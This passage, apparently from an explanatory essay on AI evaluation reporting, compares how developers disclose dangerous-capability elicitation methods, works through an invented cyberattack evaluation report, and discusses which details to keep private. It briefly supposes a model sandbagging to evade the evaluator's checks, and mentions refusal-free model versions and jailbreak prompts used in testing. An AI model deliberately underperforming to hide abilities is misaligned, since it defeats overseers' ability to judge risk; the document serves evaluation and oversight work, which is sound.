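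These scores measure written commitments, which can differ from what a company reports. OpenAI scored 90%, but its o3 report didn't meet STREAM's minimum for describing elicitation methods. OpenAI may have done the elicitation work without publishing the details.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, checked what eight companies had disclosed by November 2025 against the Code's Appendix 3.2. It found some elicitation methods in documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It entered "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

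The three companies that disclosed methods differed in what they revealed:

- Anthropic reported flexible token limits, tools and context resets for cybersecurity tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and versions of the model that don't refuse for tests involving biological and other weapons.
- OpenAI reported 12 attempts per task in some cybersecurity tests of GPT-5. It also listed fine-tuning, scaffolds and prompting, but not which tests it had used each of them for.
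- Google DeepMind reported between 10 and 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. For AI research tasks, it compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours.

Google DeepMind's comparison is especially useful because both options take about 32 hours in total, so it tests whether many short runs do better than a few long ones. A reader couldn't work that out from a single time limit. These assessments are about a year old, so they don't cover the reports that accompanied models released in late 2026.

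### An invented report

A short report can include every item on the list. The invented example below concerns a model that customers can use only through its developer's servers. The developer has decided that the model would be dangerous if a specified criminal group could use it to break into at least 50% of 200 simulated small-business networks.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Threat actor | Five criminals with ordinary programming skills who attack many small businesses. They use normal customer accounts and can spend $50 on each target. |
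| Version and safeguards | The release version, retrained not to refuse, with all filters off. |
| Budget | 20 million tokens per attempt, costing about $5. With ten attempts, the score is 30% at 10 million tokens and 31% at 20 million, a slope of about 3 points per tenfold increase. |
| Attempts | Ten per network, and one success is enough. The score is 14% for one attempt and 31% for ten, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of 36%. Five attempts of 40 million tokens score 29%. |
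| Help | Public manuals for the target software, but no hints. |
| Search | 600 staff hours and $40,000 of computing, using separate development tasks. The last doubling of effort gained 2 points. Multi-agent scaffolds and model-written prompts did not help. |
| Known-answer checks | The procedure recovered at least 80% of the hidden ability in nine of ten locked models, and almost none in the tenth. |
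| Repaired and excluded runs | Of 2,000 runs, the team reran 60 after a tool crashed and counted 12 cheating runs as failures. It excluded none. |
| Margin and expiry | 6 points for missed elicitation, the largest gain a second team achieved on earlier models, plus 1 point a month for better public methods. The conclusion expires after six months. |

The adjusted score at the end of six months is $36 + 6 + 6 = 48\%$, just below the danger level. The report therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that, for the next six months, this group is unlikely to be able to break into half of such networks through the hosted service at $50 each. It doesn't show that the model is incapable of such attacks, since it succeeded against 31% of the networks.

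The report also doesn't show that the model is safe in the hands of a group that can spend $500 on each target, enough for a hundred attempts. The evaluator made only ten attempts per network, so it can't estimate pass@100 directly. Singh and Singh's certificate bounds it between 25% and 99%. A Beta-Binomial curve fitted to the scores for one and ten attempts forecasts 46%, and adding the 6 points for missed elicitation raises this to 52%, above the danger level. If the report had given only the single-attempt score of 14%, the model might have looked safe in the hands of both groups.

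If the real model is sandbagging in the same way as the tenth locked model, the evaluator's procedure would probably miss it, and the 6-point margin might be far too small. The conclusion would also no longer apply if the developer published the weights.

### What should stay private?

Most of this information is safe to publish. Token limits, numbers of attempts, staff hours and safety margins give an attacker little practical help. The dangerous details are those an attacker could reuse, such as working jailbreak prompts, fine-tuning data, the code for the best scaffold, and hints for getting past the hardest step of an attack. A test question can also be dangerous if it identifies a pathogen or describes a laboratory method.

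McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving such details out of the public report and giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, which then provides a statement for the report. Under STREAM, a developer that does this loses no credit for the missing details. The developer can also publish a sample question with the sensitive words blacked out, so that readers can still see how difficult the test is.

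An evaluator can often publish the size of an improvement without the method. If a report states that one change to the scaffold raised the score from 35% to 46%, readers learn that the search was still productive, and the third party can see the code. But sometimes even the size is sensitive. If a report on an open-weight model revealed that fine-tuning added 20 points and prompting only 1, attackers would know to focus on fine-tuning. In that case, the evaluator could publish the combined gain and give the breakdown only to the third party.

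A detailed list of failed methods would also help attackers by saving them time, but other evaluators could use it to avoid repeating work. The UK's AI Security Institute has called for common tools and norms for elicitation, and for places where organisations can exchange results responsibly. If evaluators shared the details there, the public report could name only the broad types of method that failed.

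The *Code of Practice for GPAI* lets companies remove commercially sensitive information from the public summary of a Model Report, as well as details that would weaken their safeguards. Labelling each removal with its reason would help readers. Otherwise, a company could present an embarrassing gap in its testing as a security precaution.

The third party's statement is useful only if readers know what the third party checked. A statement that the developer "followed best practice" is weak evidence, because the third party may have only read the developer's own documents. The statement is much more convincing if the third party reran some of the tasks or spent several weeks trying to beat the score. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests.

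Readers also need to know that the third party was free to disagree. None of the twelve company policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* earned any credit for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Under the Code, though, when outsiders test a model after its release, the company normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days. When they test it before release, the company must include any available reports in its Model Report, within the limits of confidentiality, and let the evaluators control publication of their findings.
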